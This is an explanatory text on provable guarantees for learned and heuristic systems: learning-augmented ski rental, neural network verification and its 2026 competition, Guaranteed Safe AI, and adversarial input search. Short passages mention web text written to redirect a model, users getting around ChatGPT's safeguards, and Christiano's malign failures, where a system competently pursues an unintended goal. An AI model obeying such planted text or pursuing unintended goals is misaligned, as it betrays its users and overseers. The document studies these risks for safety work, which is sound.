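Research on *learning-augmented algorithms* covers decisions of this sort, in which a rule receives a prediction that may be wrong. Researchers describe a rule by up to three properties, each based on the ratio of the rule's cost to the lowest cost possible with hindsight.

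- **Consistency** is the largest ratio that can occur when the prediction is exactly right.
- **Robustness** is the largest ratio that can occur for any input and any prediction.
- **Smoothness** is a bound on the ratio that depends on the size of the prediction error, and loosens as the error grows.

The halfway rule in section 1 belongs to a family that Purohit and colleagues introduced in 2018. Renting costs 1 a day and buying costs B. The skier chooses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least B days, the skier buys at the start of day λB. If it is for fewer, the skier waits until the start of day B/λ. (Both are rounded up to whole days.)

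The consistency is 1 + λ. If a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays just under λB in rent plus B to buy, while the optimal cost is B. If a forecast of a short season is right, the season ends before the skier buys, so renting throughout was optimal.

The robustness is 1 + 1/λ, which is the cost ratio in both worst cases, the same two as for the halfway rule. If the snow melts on the day of an early purchase, the skier has paid about λB + B, while renting would have cost λB. If a season forecast to be short lasts until day B/λ, the skier pays about B/λ + B, while buying at once would have cost B.

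For B = 100, some of the choices are:

| λ | Buys on day (long forecast) | Buys on day (short forecast) | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

The row for λ = 1/2 describes the halfway rule. Its worst costs in section 1 were 149 against 50 and 299 against 100, which are ratios of 2.98 and 2.99, just under the guaranteed limit of 3.

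Zhao and colleagues give the smoothness bound for this rule as 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) × OPT), where η is the forecast error in days and OPT is the optimal cost, so smaller errors give a lower bound. With λ = 1/2, a forecast of 110 days and a season of 90, the bound is 1.5 + 20/45, or about 1.94, and the actual ratio is 149/90, about 1.66. At this λ, the bound improves on the flat limit of 3 only if the error is less than three quarters of the optimal cost.

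### Why no deterministic rule does much better

Wei and Zhang proved that for large B no deterministic rule can improve on both numbers at once, as Li, Christianson and Li (2025) recount in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*.

Suppose a deterministic rule for this problem receives a forecast of a very long season and buys on day k. If the forecast is right, the skier pays k − 1 + B against an optimum of B, so a consistency of 1 + λ requires k to be at most λB + 1. If the season instead ends on day k, the skier has still paid k − 1 + B, but renting throughout would have cost k. The ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/k, which is at least 1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1), and this bound approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. For B = 100 and λ = 1/2, any deterministic rule with a consistency of 1.5 must have a robustness of at least 2.94.

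The argument uses only a forecast of a long season, which leaves room for improvement when the forecast is short. Li and colleagues showed that the standard rule isn't the best response to every forecast. When the forecast is 30 days, a skier who plans to buy on day 100 instead of day 200 pays the same if the forecast is right, because the season ends before either day. This skier also never pays more than twice the optimum. If the season lasts 500 days, the skier who buys on day 100 pays 199, and one who waits until day 200 pays 299.

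Buying on day 100 can be expensive when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is 95 days and the season lasts 105, the patient skier pays 105 and the one who buys on day 100 pays 199. Li and colleagues therefore also designed rules whose performance stays close to their consistency when the forecast is slightly off. They cite work showing that some algorithms with an optimal pair of consistency and robustness get sharply worse after a small error, so the pair alone is not enough to judge a rule.

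Randomised rules have a different trade-off. Without a forecast, a skier who draws the purchase day from a suitable distribution pays on average at most about 1.58 times the optimum, compared with a guarantee of 2 times the optimum for the best deterministic rule.

### Mixing in a little trust

Tossing a coin to decide between following an untrusted forecast and following a safe rule gives no worst-case guarantee if the forecast-following rule has no bound of its own. Consider a skier who trusts a forecast of 30 days and never buys. If the season lasts 10,000 days, this skier pays 10,000. A fair coin between this plan and buying on day 100 costs 5,099.50 on average, 51 times the optimum, and the ratio grows with the length of the season. Weighting the coin 99 to 1 towards the safe rule only slows the growth. As Zhao and colleagues point out, any fixed chance of following an unbounded rule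 leaves the mixture unbounded. The halfway rule avoids this problem because the skier who defers still buys eventually.

Averaging the two plans can also fail. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a business that must buy a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and pays an extra charge based on its largest single purchase. If the business buys a weighted average of what the forecast and a safe rule suggest, it takes on a fixed fraction of any needless peak in the advice, and the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of time steps. The paper's alternative rule follows the advice only while the running cost of doing so, including the peak charge, stays within a budget. This rule achieves the best possible trade-off up to a constant factor. In tests on historical prices from four regions of the US grid, rules that used day-ahead prices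 as forecasts came within about 20% of the optimum on average.

In some problems, a rule can be optimal when the prediction is right and still have a finite bound when it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe such a method, called Guard and published in 2025, for computer caches. A cache holds k pages of data in fast memory and must discard one to make room for another. The best page to discard is the one that will go unrequested for the longest time, and a network can be used to predict which one that is. If the cache always follows the predictions, its misses, which are requests for pages it does not hold, can exceed the minimum by any factor. Guard protects certain pages from being discarded. It is still optimal when the predictions are perfect, and it limits the expected misses to 2H + 2 times the minimum however wrong they are, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). For 100 pages that is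 about 12.4 times the minimum, compared with about 5.2 for the best randomised rules that use no prediction. Guard depends on particular features of caching, and its proof covers only certain ways of using the predictions.

### Choosing λ

The forecast's error is the difference between the forecast and the actual length of the season, so nobody knows it until the season is over. The skier therefore cannot set λ based on the error, although they would like to set it low when the forecast is good and high when it is bad.

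A rule for choosing λ may use information available before the season starts, such as the forecaster's record in past winters or its stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues caution that adjusting trust in this way needs its own proof. The proof is easy for the skier if λ is fixed before the season starts and never falls below 1/2. The cost then stays below three times the optimum however the skier chose λ, because the bound holds for each such λ separately. Bad confidence scores can remove the benefit of adjusting λ, but they cannot break this bound. Without a lower limit on λ, an overconfident forecaster could make the worst-case cost arbitrarily large relative to the optimum.

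### Language models and chains of components

The skier could get the prediction by asking a language model how long the season will last and having a small program extract a number of days from the reply. The bound of three still holds, whatever that number is, but the program needs a default for replies that contain no number.

Guarantees beyond that bound are harder to get. Consistency and smoothness need a definition of the prediction's error, and free text has none until someone supplies it. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no result that proves such a property for a particular language model without assuming something about its answers. The closest case they discuss is work on data stream statistics, whose theorems assume a predictor that correctly identifies the most frequent items. The experiments used ChatGPT and Gemini as the predictor, but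 good results there do not prove that either model meets the assumption on every stream. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the probability a model gives to its own wording does not reliably measure whether the answer is right, which makes it a poor basis for setting λ.

The bound also assumes that the model affects the outcome only through the number it predicts. A model that reads web pages may come across text written to redirect it. If it can also make purchases, a theorem about rental days no longer describes the system.

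Systems often contain several learned components, and the bounds on each one don't automatically carry over to the whole. Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which a bound on the whole system can be proved. For example, a company might make several rent-or-buy decisions, each with a robustness of 3. If the costs add up and the best overall plan is the sum of the best separate plans, the total cost is also within a factor of 3 of the best overall plan's. If sharing equipment could halve the cost of the best overall plan, the proven factor rises to 6.

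When one component's output becomes the next one's input, the second component's bound is relative to the best solution for that input, which may be worse than the best solution to the whole problem. Suppose one program divides parcels among vans, and another plans each van's route to within 1.5 times the shortest for those parcels. If a bad division can make the shortest routes four times as long as they need to be, the drivers may travel six times the necessary distance. Perfect route planning would only reduce this to four times. Neither program's own guarantee provides the factor of four, which has to come from an analysis of how the division affects the routes.

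The ratios also leave out the cost of the predictions. A forecast that costs 5 adds only 5% to a purchase of 100, but it adds 50% to the 10 that a skier pays to rent for ten days.

### Kosoy's list

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI agents, has considered how far this approach might extend beyond ski rental and shortest paths to general AI systems. Kosoy's comment on *Modeling versus Implementation*, an online post about what such theories are for, describes a scale of four levels. At level 1, the theorems concern the exact algorithm that runs. At level 2, they concern an idealised algorithm that is feasible in principle, and the real code follows it closely. At level 3, the code is only inspired by the idealised algorithm and relies heavily on heuristics. At level 4, the theory describes something that could never run, and one hopes that real systems resemble it.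 For safety, Kosoy wants to be as close to level 1 as possible, and lists ways to include a heuristic without dropping below level 2.

One approach is to conjecture that the heuristic has the property the proof requires, and to support the conjecture with tests. Sahay's networks are an example. The theorem about A* is sound, but its premise about the estimate is supported by tests rather than a proof.

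Another approach is to design the algorithm around the heuristic so that the whole system is safe, without proving anything about the heuristic itself. The heuristic might supply each suggestion with a formal certificate that a simple program can check, as a later section discusses. Or one might prove that, whatever the heuristic suggests, the whole system does not do much worse than some fixed simple policy, such as doing nothing. Focal search and the halfway skier are close to this second option, but their guarantees are stronger because they compare the result with the optimum. Kosoy allows that the proof may need a weak assumption about the heuristic, such as a limit on its computing power.

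A comparison with doing nothing is useful only where doing nothing is acceptable. That is true for a program that suggests trades, but a program landing an aircraft needs a backup controller that can land it. The designer must also be able to write a formula for the quantity that the proof bounds. For the skier, that quantity is a sum of money, but the charity in section 2 that wanted financial advice had no such formula.

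Kosoy's last suggestion, labelled "very fresh idea, quite speculative", applies when even that kind of proof is out of reach. One might prove that the system is safe with high probability if the heuristic's answers are random or, more ambitiously, if they come from any procedure in some broad class that has access to a source of near-random answers. A real heuristic might fall outside the class. The proof would then guarantee nothing about it, though Kosoy would still count the proof as some evidence that the design is robust. The strength of that evidence depends on how the heuristic's errors are distributed, and a trained network's errors tend to have a pattern. For example, a forecaster trained on mild winters may be wrong in every harsh one, and a design that tolerates scattered errors could still fail when the errors are all in the same direction.

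## Proving bounds on the trained network itself

The guarantees for focal search and the halfway skier come from the rules around the network, so their proofs don't depend on its weights. When the network's output is itself the decision, there is no such rule, and a bound has to be proved from the weights. *Neural network verification* is the task of proving that a network's outputs satisfy a given condition for every input in a given region, or finding a counterexample, an input in the region for which the condition fails.

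A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The pilot receives the instruction with the lowest score. A condition to prove might be that the network never advises a sharp left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left. Too many inputs fit that description to test them all, so a verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

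### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The largest possible sum uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest uses the opposite ends. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces a negative sum with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of the range. Repeating this layer by layer gives an output range that is certain to contain every value the network can produce on the region.

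Interval propagation takes little more time than running the network, but the range it returns can be much too wide. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. If x lies between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation returns a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. An output of 1 would require the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, which is impossible because both depend on the same x, but interval propagation doesn't track that dependence. In a deep network, each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the layer before it.

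### Linear relaxation

A better method expresses the bounds in terms of x, so that matching terms can cancel. ReLU has a bend at zero, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of its graph, and at least ax for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − ax. With a = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and leave 1/2. The same argument with the signs reversed gives a lower bound of −1/2, so the range is half as wide as before. A slope of a = 0 or a = 1 would give an upper bound of 1, no better than with intervals. The best verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

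No choice of lines does better than 1/2 here, because a straight line that is at or above ReLU at both −1 and 1 must be at least 1/2 at x = 0, where the true value is 0.

### Branch-and-bound

The remaining error disappears if we treat negative and positive x separately. Both terms are 0 when x is at most 0, and both equal x when x is at least 0, so their difference is always 0. ReLU is a straight line on each side of the bend, so the linear bounds are exact in both cases. Splitting would help much less with intervals alone. On the positive half, the interval bounds would still be −1 to 1, and proving that the output never exceeds 0.1 would require cutting that half into ten pieces.

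Branch-and-bound computes bounds for the whole region, and if they don't prove the condition, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample. For a ReLU network it always finishes in principle, because once it has fixed which side of its bend each unit is on, the network is a linear formula.

Splitting can produce too many parts to check one by one. Only units whose input can be either negative or positive need splitting, but 50 such units have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Good bounds usually settle most combinations in large groups, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. One set of test problems encodes logic puzzles from an NP-hard family as small networks, so finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle.

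A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. Splitting each range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers. Tools therefore tend to split inputs on small problems and units on large ones.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a condition and a time limit, often a minute or two. The main track had 3,373 instances from 24 sets of problems, including image and malware classification, aircraft control, power grids and database software. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million. Thirteen tools took part, and these four scored highest:

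| Tool | Instances solved | Share | Verdicts counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck uses similar methods. Its two developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

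The overall share of instances solved depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and both leading tools solved all of these. The winner solved 63% of the instances on image classifiers that were trained to resist small changes and chosen partly because they were hard to verify. It solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within about two minutes each. The first attempts on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

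Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a higher share for the same winner, 95.4% (2,575 of 2,699 instances). But the 2026 main track included several harder sets that had been in a secondary track the year before. On the 14 sets that appeared under the same name in both main tracks, the winner's share rose from 95.3% to 96.5%. Some instances changed between the years, so this is only a rough measure of progress.

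All these networks are small compared with language models. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. That network, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 instances, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The competition also includes small image classifiers that use the transformer, the design used in language models. These classifiers have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The winner solved 61.5% of the instances that used them, slightly fewer than the year before.

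### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 wrong verdicts in the main track, a count that includes both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or did not work. One new tool produced 955 of the wrong verdicts, and its developer blamed a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

False proofs are more dangerous and harder to notice. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 instances, while the winner proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence that ACT's proofs were right, because the problem set's designers had already removed most instances with counterexamples and warned that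 the set might not expose faulty verifiers.

A tool called NNV had a similar result in 2025, when it came first on one set of image problems by claiming 190 proofs out of 200. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results under a rule that allowed counterexamples a rounding error of one in a million. Under that rule, 19 of the proofs counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the set fell from 100 to 0.

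Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a condition on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof about the mathematical network therefore doesn't automatically cover the program that runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) verifies the code itself, including its rounding, on 912 test problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

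One safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it sound in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce checkable proofs.

### What "small changes do not change the label" leaves out

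A proof establishes only the condition that someone wrote down. For image classifiers, the usual condition is *local robustness*, which requires the network to give the same label to a given image and to every image whose pixels each differ from it by at most a small amount ε. A common choice of ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

This condition does not require the label to be right. A network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it for every image and every ε. Researchers therefore also report the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. For one classifier in the 2026 competition, that share was 66.0% at ε = 2/255, while its ordinary accuracy was 83.5%.

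Each proof covers only images that are within ε of a particular test image at every pixel, and a new photograph will almost certainly fall outside all of these regions. The 66.0% is therefore a statistical estimate of how often a similar proof would succeed on new images, even though each proof is a worst-case result.

Many harmless changes to a picture are also large when measured pixel by pixel. Moving the camera slightly, for example, changes thousands of pixels. One set of problems in the competition deals with camera movement directly, but only with tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Sometimes a small change should alter the output. If a loan rule has an income threshold, a robustness condition for an applicant just above it would require the wrong decision for an applicant just below it.

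Text is harder still, because there is no obvious measure of a small change in meaning. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each test starts with a sentence and several rephrasings of it. A language model converts every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around those points. A new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and much of the box may correspond to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Even this limited guarantee fails for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, because they contain points that the classifier gets wrong.

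In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) deliberately call such conditions "properties" rather than "specifications". The distinction is useful because a network can satisfy a list of properties and still not do what its users want.

Some conditions are much closer to what users want. For example, a network that predicts how to run a power grid should respect limits on voltage and on the power in each line, and engineers already have formulas for these. One set of problems in the competition tests whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The winner solved 68 of the 69 problems and found counterexamples in six of those.

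### Guaranteed Safe AI

Conditions on a network's outputs don't directly limit what happens in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to close that gap with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
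- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

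The proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. For example, one set of problems in the verification competition involves checking whether a network keeps a simulated drone stable, with the drone's physics represented by a second small network trained to imitate them. A proof of stability applies only to these imitated physics, so the real drone can still crash if it behaves differently in a strong wind, even though the proof is valid.

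Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that it is difficult to specify a goal without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and what people intended, and they count this gap among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. They propose that the world model should, where feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur. Where the right model or specification is uncertain, the verifier can use several, or a probability distribution over them. They also suggest that harm may be easier to define for one use than in general. They add that testing depends on strong assumptions too. For example, a self-driving car's record over a million miles may no longer apply if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around it.

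These responses are convincing for a drone or a power grid, where engineers can write down the physics and measure the model's error. Allowing for stronger winds than the drone will ever meet makes the proof harder, but the result covers the real wind. The responses are much less convincing for a general assistant. A cautious model of how people might react to advice would have to allow for almost any reaction, and then hardly any advice would be provably safe. Proving that the system satisfies several specifications protects against a harm only if at least one of them covers it.

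The competition results suggest that today's tools could not verify a large language model by analysing its weights. However, the proposal doesn't require that approach. It could instead require the AI system to supply a proof with each plan or piece of code it produces, like the certificates on Kosoy's list.

### Does incompleteness rule out verification?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but a million random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

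In Hasan's theorem, a single string x encodes an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should follow. According to the theorem, for any fixed, sound proof system there is a threshold such that, when n is above it, the proof system can never prove a statement of the form "x follows the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for some very large n.
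2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that establishes a statement of this form for that n, and prints the x it mentions.
3. This program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only needs to contain the number n, which takes about log n symbols.
4. So a program much shorter than n prints x, although the system has proved that no program of length n or less can. A sound system cannot prove something false, so the supposition was wrong.

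The argument is correct, but it does not depend on the policy. It restates Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem, that a proof system cannot prove that particular strings have high complexity, with a second claim added. The system cannot prove the combined statement because it cannot prove the claim about complexity.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a case follows the policy without proving anything about how complex the case is. Suppose a system's inputs and outputs are binary strings, and the policy is that the first digit of the output must be 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, so there are compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity, as Hasan's theorem assumes. Yet a verifier can certify all of them by reading one digit.

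The paper recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a general verifier. This would not get around the supposed limit, because if a proof system contained no proof that some output complies, there would be no proof to attach. The recommendation may still be a good idea for other reasons.

The theorem therefore rules out proving that individual cases are highly complex, but safety rarely requires such proofs. It does not affect the methods in this section, since branch-and-bound can in principle settle any condition of the kind used here for a ReLU network over a bounded region of inputs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but a designer can avoid this kind of limit by choosing a system whose behaviour a verifier can analyse. For trained networks, the practical obstacles are the time a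 proof takes and the difficulty of stating what to prove.

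## Searching for the inputs on which a procedure does worst

When a verifier cannot prove a condition, it sometimes returns a counterexample. An engineer who has no hope of a proof can still search for counterexamples alone. For a heuristic that maximises some value, the task is to find the input x with the largest

gap(x) = benchmark(x) − heuristic(x),

where heuristic(x) is the value of the heuristic's solution and benchmark(x) is the value of a better one, ideally the best possible. For costs, the two terms change places.

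Let W be the largest gap on any allowed input. If a search finds an input with a gap of 100, then W is at least 100. However the search found that input, anyone can confirm the bound by running both procedures on it. A search that finds no large gap puts no upper limit on W, because it may have missed the inputs where the gap is large.

*MetaEase*, a preprint about a search tool of the same name, describes a hill-climbing search for bad inputs to a rule for routing network traffic. The search repeatedly makes small changes to an input that increase the gap between the rule's result and the optimal one. Four runs from random starting points took 20 minutes each and found a gap of zero. A fifth run, from an input that the researchers had picked by hand, found a gap of 398 in five minutes, on a network whose links each have a capacity of 100. The first four runs alone would have wrongly suggested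 that the rule was optimal.

A search that finds no bad input proves that none exists only if it covers every input, either by checking each one or by ruling out whole regions, as branch-and-bound does.

### MetaOpt: the search as one optimisation problem

Microsoft has used a heuristic called demand pinning to route data between its sites. The heuristic sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the larger demands in the remaining capacity.

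Suppose the links from site 1 to site 2 and from site 2 to site 3 can each carry 100, and a longer detour from 1 to 3 can carry 50. Users want to send 50 from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the demand from 1 to 3 through site 2. That leaves 50 on each link for the other two demands, so the network carries 150 in total. The best routing sends the first demand over the detour and carries all 250.

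*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that finds such examples on much larger networks. It treats the search as a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level finds the demands that make the gap as large as possible, and the inner level computes both the best routing for those demands and the heuristic's. Standard solvers can't handle nested problems like this, so MetaOpt merges the two levels.

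The best routing is easy to merge because the solver maximizes the gap, which grows as this routing carries more. The solver can therefore choose the demands and this routing together. The heuristic's routing is harder to merge because the gap also grows as that routing carries less. Without further conditions, the solver would have it carry nothing and report an enormous gap that the real heuristic never produces.

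MetaOpt therefore adds conditions that only a routing the heuristic could choose will meet. After handling the small demands, demand pinning solves a linear maximisation problem. Every such problem has a dual, a minimisation problem whose value is never lower than the original's and equals it when both are solved optimally. MetaOpt can require the routing and a dual solution to have equal values, which forces the routing to carry as much traffic as the heuristic's would.

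These conditions contain products of unknown quantities, which slow the solver down. For large networks, MetaOpt restricts the demands to a few preset values and searches clusters of sites separately before adding demands between clusters. Both shortcuts can make it miss the worst input, but the gaps it finds are still real.

On a network of 197 sites, MetaOpt found demands for which the shortfall from demand pinning was 33.9% of the network's total capacity. Real traffic tends to flow between relatively few pairs of sites, mostly near one another, but the shortfall was still 33.4% when Namyar and colleagues restricted the large demands to sites at most four links apart. An operator using demand pinning might therefore need about 30% more capacity than one using the best routing. On a network of eight sites, the largest shortfall found was 2.3%.

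In the bad inputs, many demands between distant sites were just below the threshold, and each one used up capacity on a long chain of links. Namyar and colleagues changed the rule to pin a small demand only if the two sites are also close together, and the gap they found fell by a factor of 12.5. This figure compares the worst inputs found for each rule, so the new rule's true worst-case gap could be larger than the one they found.

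They also tried running demand pinning and a second heuristic, POP, and keeping the better result, much as the repaired knapsack rule does. POP divides the demands at random into groups and gives each group an equal share of every link. It does badly when several large demands that need the same link land in the same group. Keeping the better result reduced the gap by only 6%, because MetaOpt found inputs that trigger the weaknesses of both heuristics, even though those weaknesses look unrelated.

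Occasionally a search finds an input on which a procedure does as badly as a proof allows. If First Fit takes the items from largest to smallest, it uses at most 11/9 times the optimal number of bins, plus 6/9, an exact bound that took theorists decades to establish. When the optimum is 6 bins, the bound allows 8, and MetaOpt found an input on which the rule uses 8, rediscovering the example that theorists had constructed by hand. The inputs it found for a two-dimensional version of the problem, where each item takes up both memory and processor time, for example, led Namyar and colleagues to a new theorem. For every optimal number of bins from 2 up, some input makes a common version of the rule use at least twice as many.

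### MetaEase: searching from the source code

Rewriting a heuristic as an optimisation problem can take days, according to MIT News' *Method for stress-testing cloud computing algorithms helps avoid network failures*, and doesn't work for every heuristic. Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization*, removed this step. Their tool, MetaEase, takes the heuristic's program as it is and needs a mathematical description only of the benchmark. It works as follows:

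1. **Find starting points.** A tool called KLEE runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. At each "if", it records the condition for going either way, and it then works out an input that follows each path. For demand pinning with two demands, one path pins both, another pins only the first, and so on.
2. **Estimate which way is uphill.** The slope of the gap is the benchmark's slope minus the heuristic's. MetaEase estimates the benchmark's slope from its mathematical description, without solving the whole problem again at every step. For the heuristic, it runs the program on 100 inputs near the current one, fits a smooth surface to the results and uses the slope of that surface.
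3. **Take a small step in that direction.** This is gradient ascent. The gap can jump when the program switches to another path. If a step would cause a switch, MetaEase moves instead to one of the nearby inputs that stays on the same path.
4. **Repeat from every starting point** and report the largest gap.

Karimi and colleagues tested it on eight heuristics from five kinds of problem, including traffic routing, bin packing and the greedy knapsack rule. It found the largest gap in 88% of comparisons with searches that ignore the program's code. It also matched or beat MetaOpt in most cases.

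The cases where the two tools disagree show that failing to find a large gap is weak evidence that none exists. One heuristic routes the largest 20% of demands first and then fits in the rest. For this heuristic on Abilene, a small network, MetaOpt found a gap of 0.02% of total capacity and MetaEase found 30%, although MetaOpt had four times as long to search. On two larger networks, MetaOpt found no gap, while MetaEase found gaps of 12.9% and 4.4%. MetaOpt sometimes did better. For POP on one network, MetaEase found a gap only 65% as large as MetaOpt's.

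On a fourth network, neither tool found an input on which the 20% rule fell short, and *MetaEase* describes the rule as optimal there. The rule's optimality would follow if MetaOpt's solver had finished and proved that no gap exists, but two unsuccessful searches would not prove it.

One of the eight heuristics, DOTE, is a neural network that routes traffic. The researchers trained it for the Abilene network until it reached 99.95% accuracy on test data. MetaEase then found demands for which DOTE's shortfall was 73% of Abilene's total capacity. Random sampling found a shortfall of 63%, so even a simple search could reveal a problem that the accuracy test had missed. However, the search allowed each demand to be up to twice the average link's capacity, and the demands it found may look nothing like real traffic. An operator would have to judge whether they could occur.

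### When there is no benchmark

Both tools need a benchmark that a computer can evaluate. The charity in section 2 that asked a language model for financial advice has none, so there is no gap to maximise. Without a benchmark, a user can still compare two heuristics, as Namyar and colleagues did for two ways of scheduling data packets. They found that each did much worse than the other on some inputs. Such a comparison can help someone choose between two procedures, but the search can miss inputs on which both are far from the optimum.

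MetaEase also requires numerical inputs. According to MIT News, the researchers hope to extend it to categorical inputs. Text would be harder still, because gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, and there is no sentence a tenth of the way between two others.

For open-ended tasks, a person or another model can judge whether an output is a failure. These judgments can be wrong, so the search may miss real failures or report false ones.

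### When one failure is too many

A routing rule that wastes a third of a network's capacity costs money, but the operator can replace it. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered powerful systems that might cause irreversible damage before anyone could intervene. Good average performance on the training distribution doesn't rule this out. For example, if a system makes a disastrous decision one time in a million, the chance of at least one disaster over a million independent decisions is about 63%.

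Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly, possibly to the advantage of an attacker. In a *malign* failure, it keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, but Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all of them, and hoped to rule out only the malign ones.

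The boundary between benign and malign failures isn't always clear, as Christiano acknowledged. Suppose a system predicts what someone wants and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system will use all its ability to pursue the wrong goal, so a simple prediction error becomes a malign failure.

Christiano described three routes to better worst-case performance. One was verification, perhaps with a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the specification for a faster system. Another was to examine the network's internal computation. A malign failure takes skill, and training builds skill only in the parts of a network that affect its behaviour on training data. The machinery behind a malign failure should therefore be active during training, where someone could look for it. (A later section covers methods of this kind.)

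The remaining approach was *adversarial training*. An adversary, either a person or a program, searches for inputs on which the system fails. The developer trains the system on those inputs, and the adversary tries again. This requires a judge who can recognise a catastrophic output. Christiano hoped that people with AI assistance could judge systems more capable than any unaided person.

Some failures may take far longer to find than others. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching would uncover 24 failures, and each doubling of the time would add only one more. A system in wide use is exposed to far more situations than any test can cover, so it could fail in ways that the adversary never found.

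One proposed remedy is to let the adversary change the network's internal activations directly, so it doesn't have to find an input that produces them. With too much freedom, the adversary could make any network fail, even one that is safe on every real input. The developer therefore has to limit the changes without ruling out any failure that a real input could cause.

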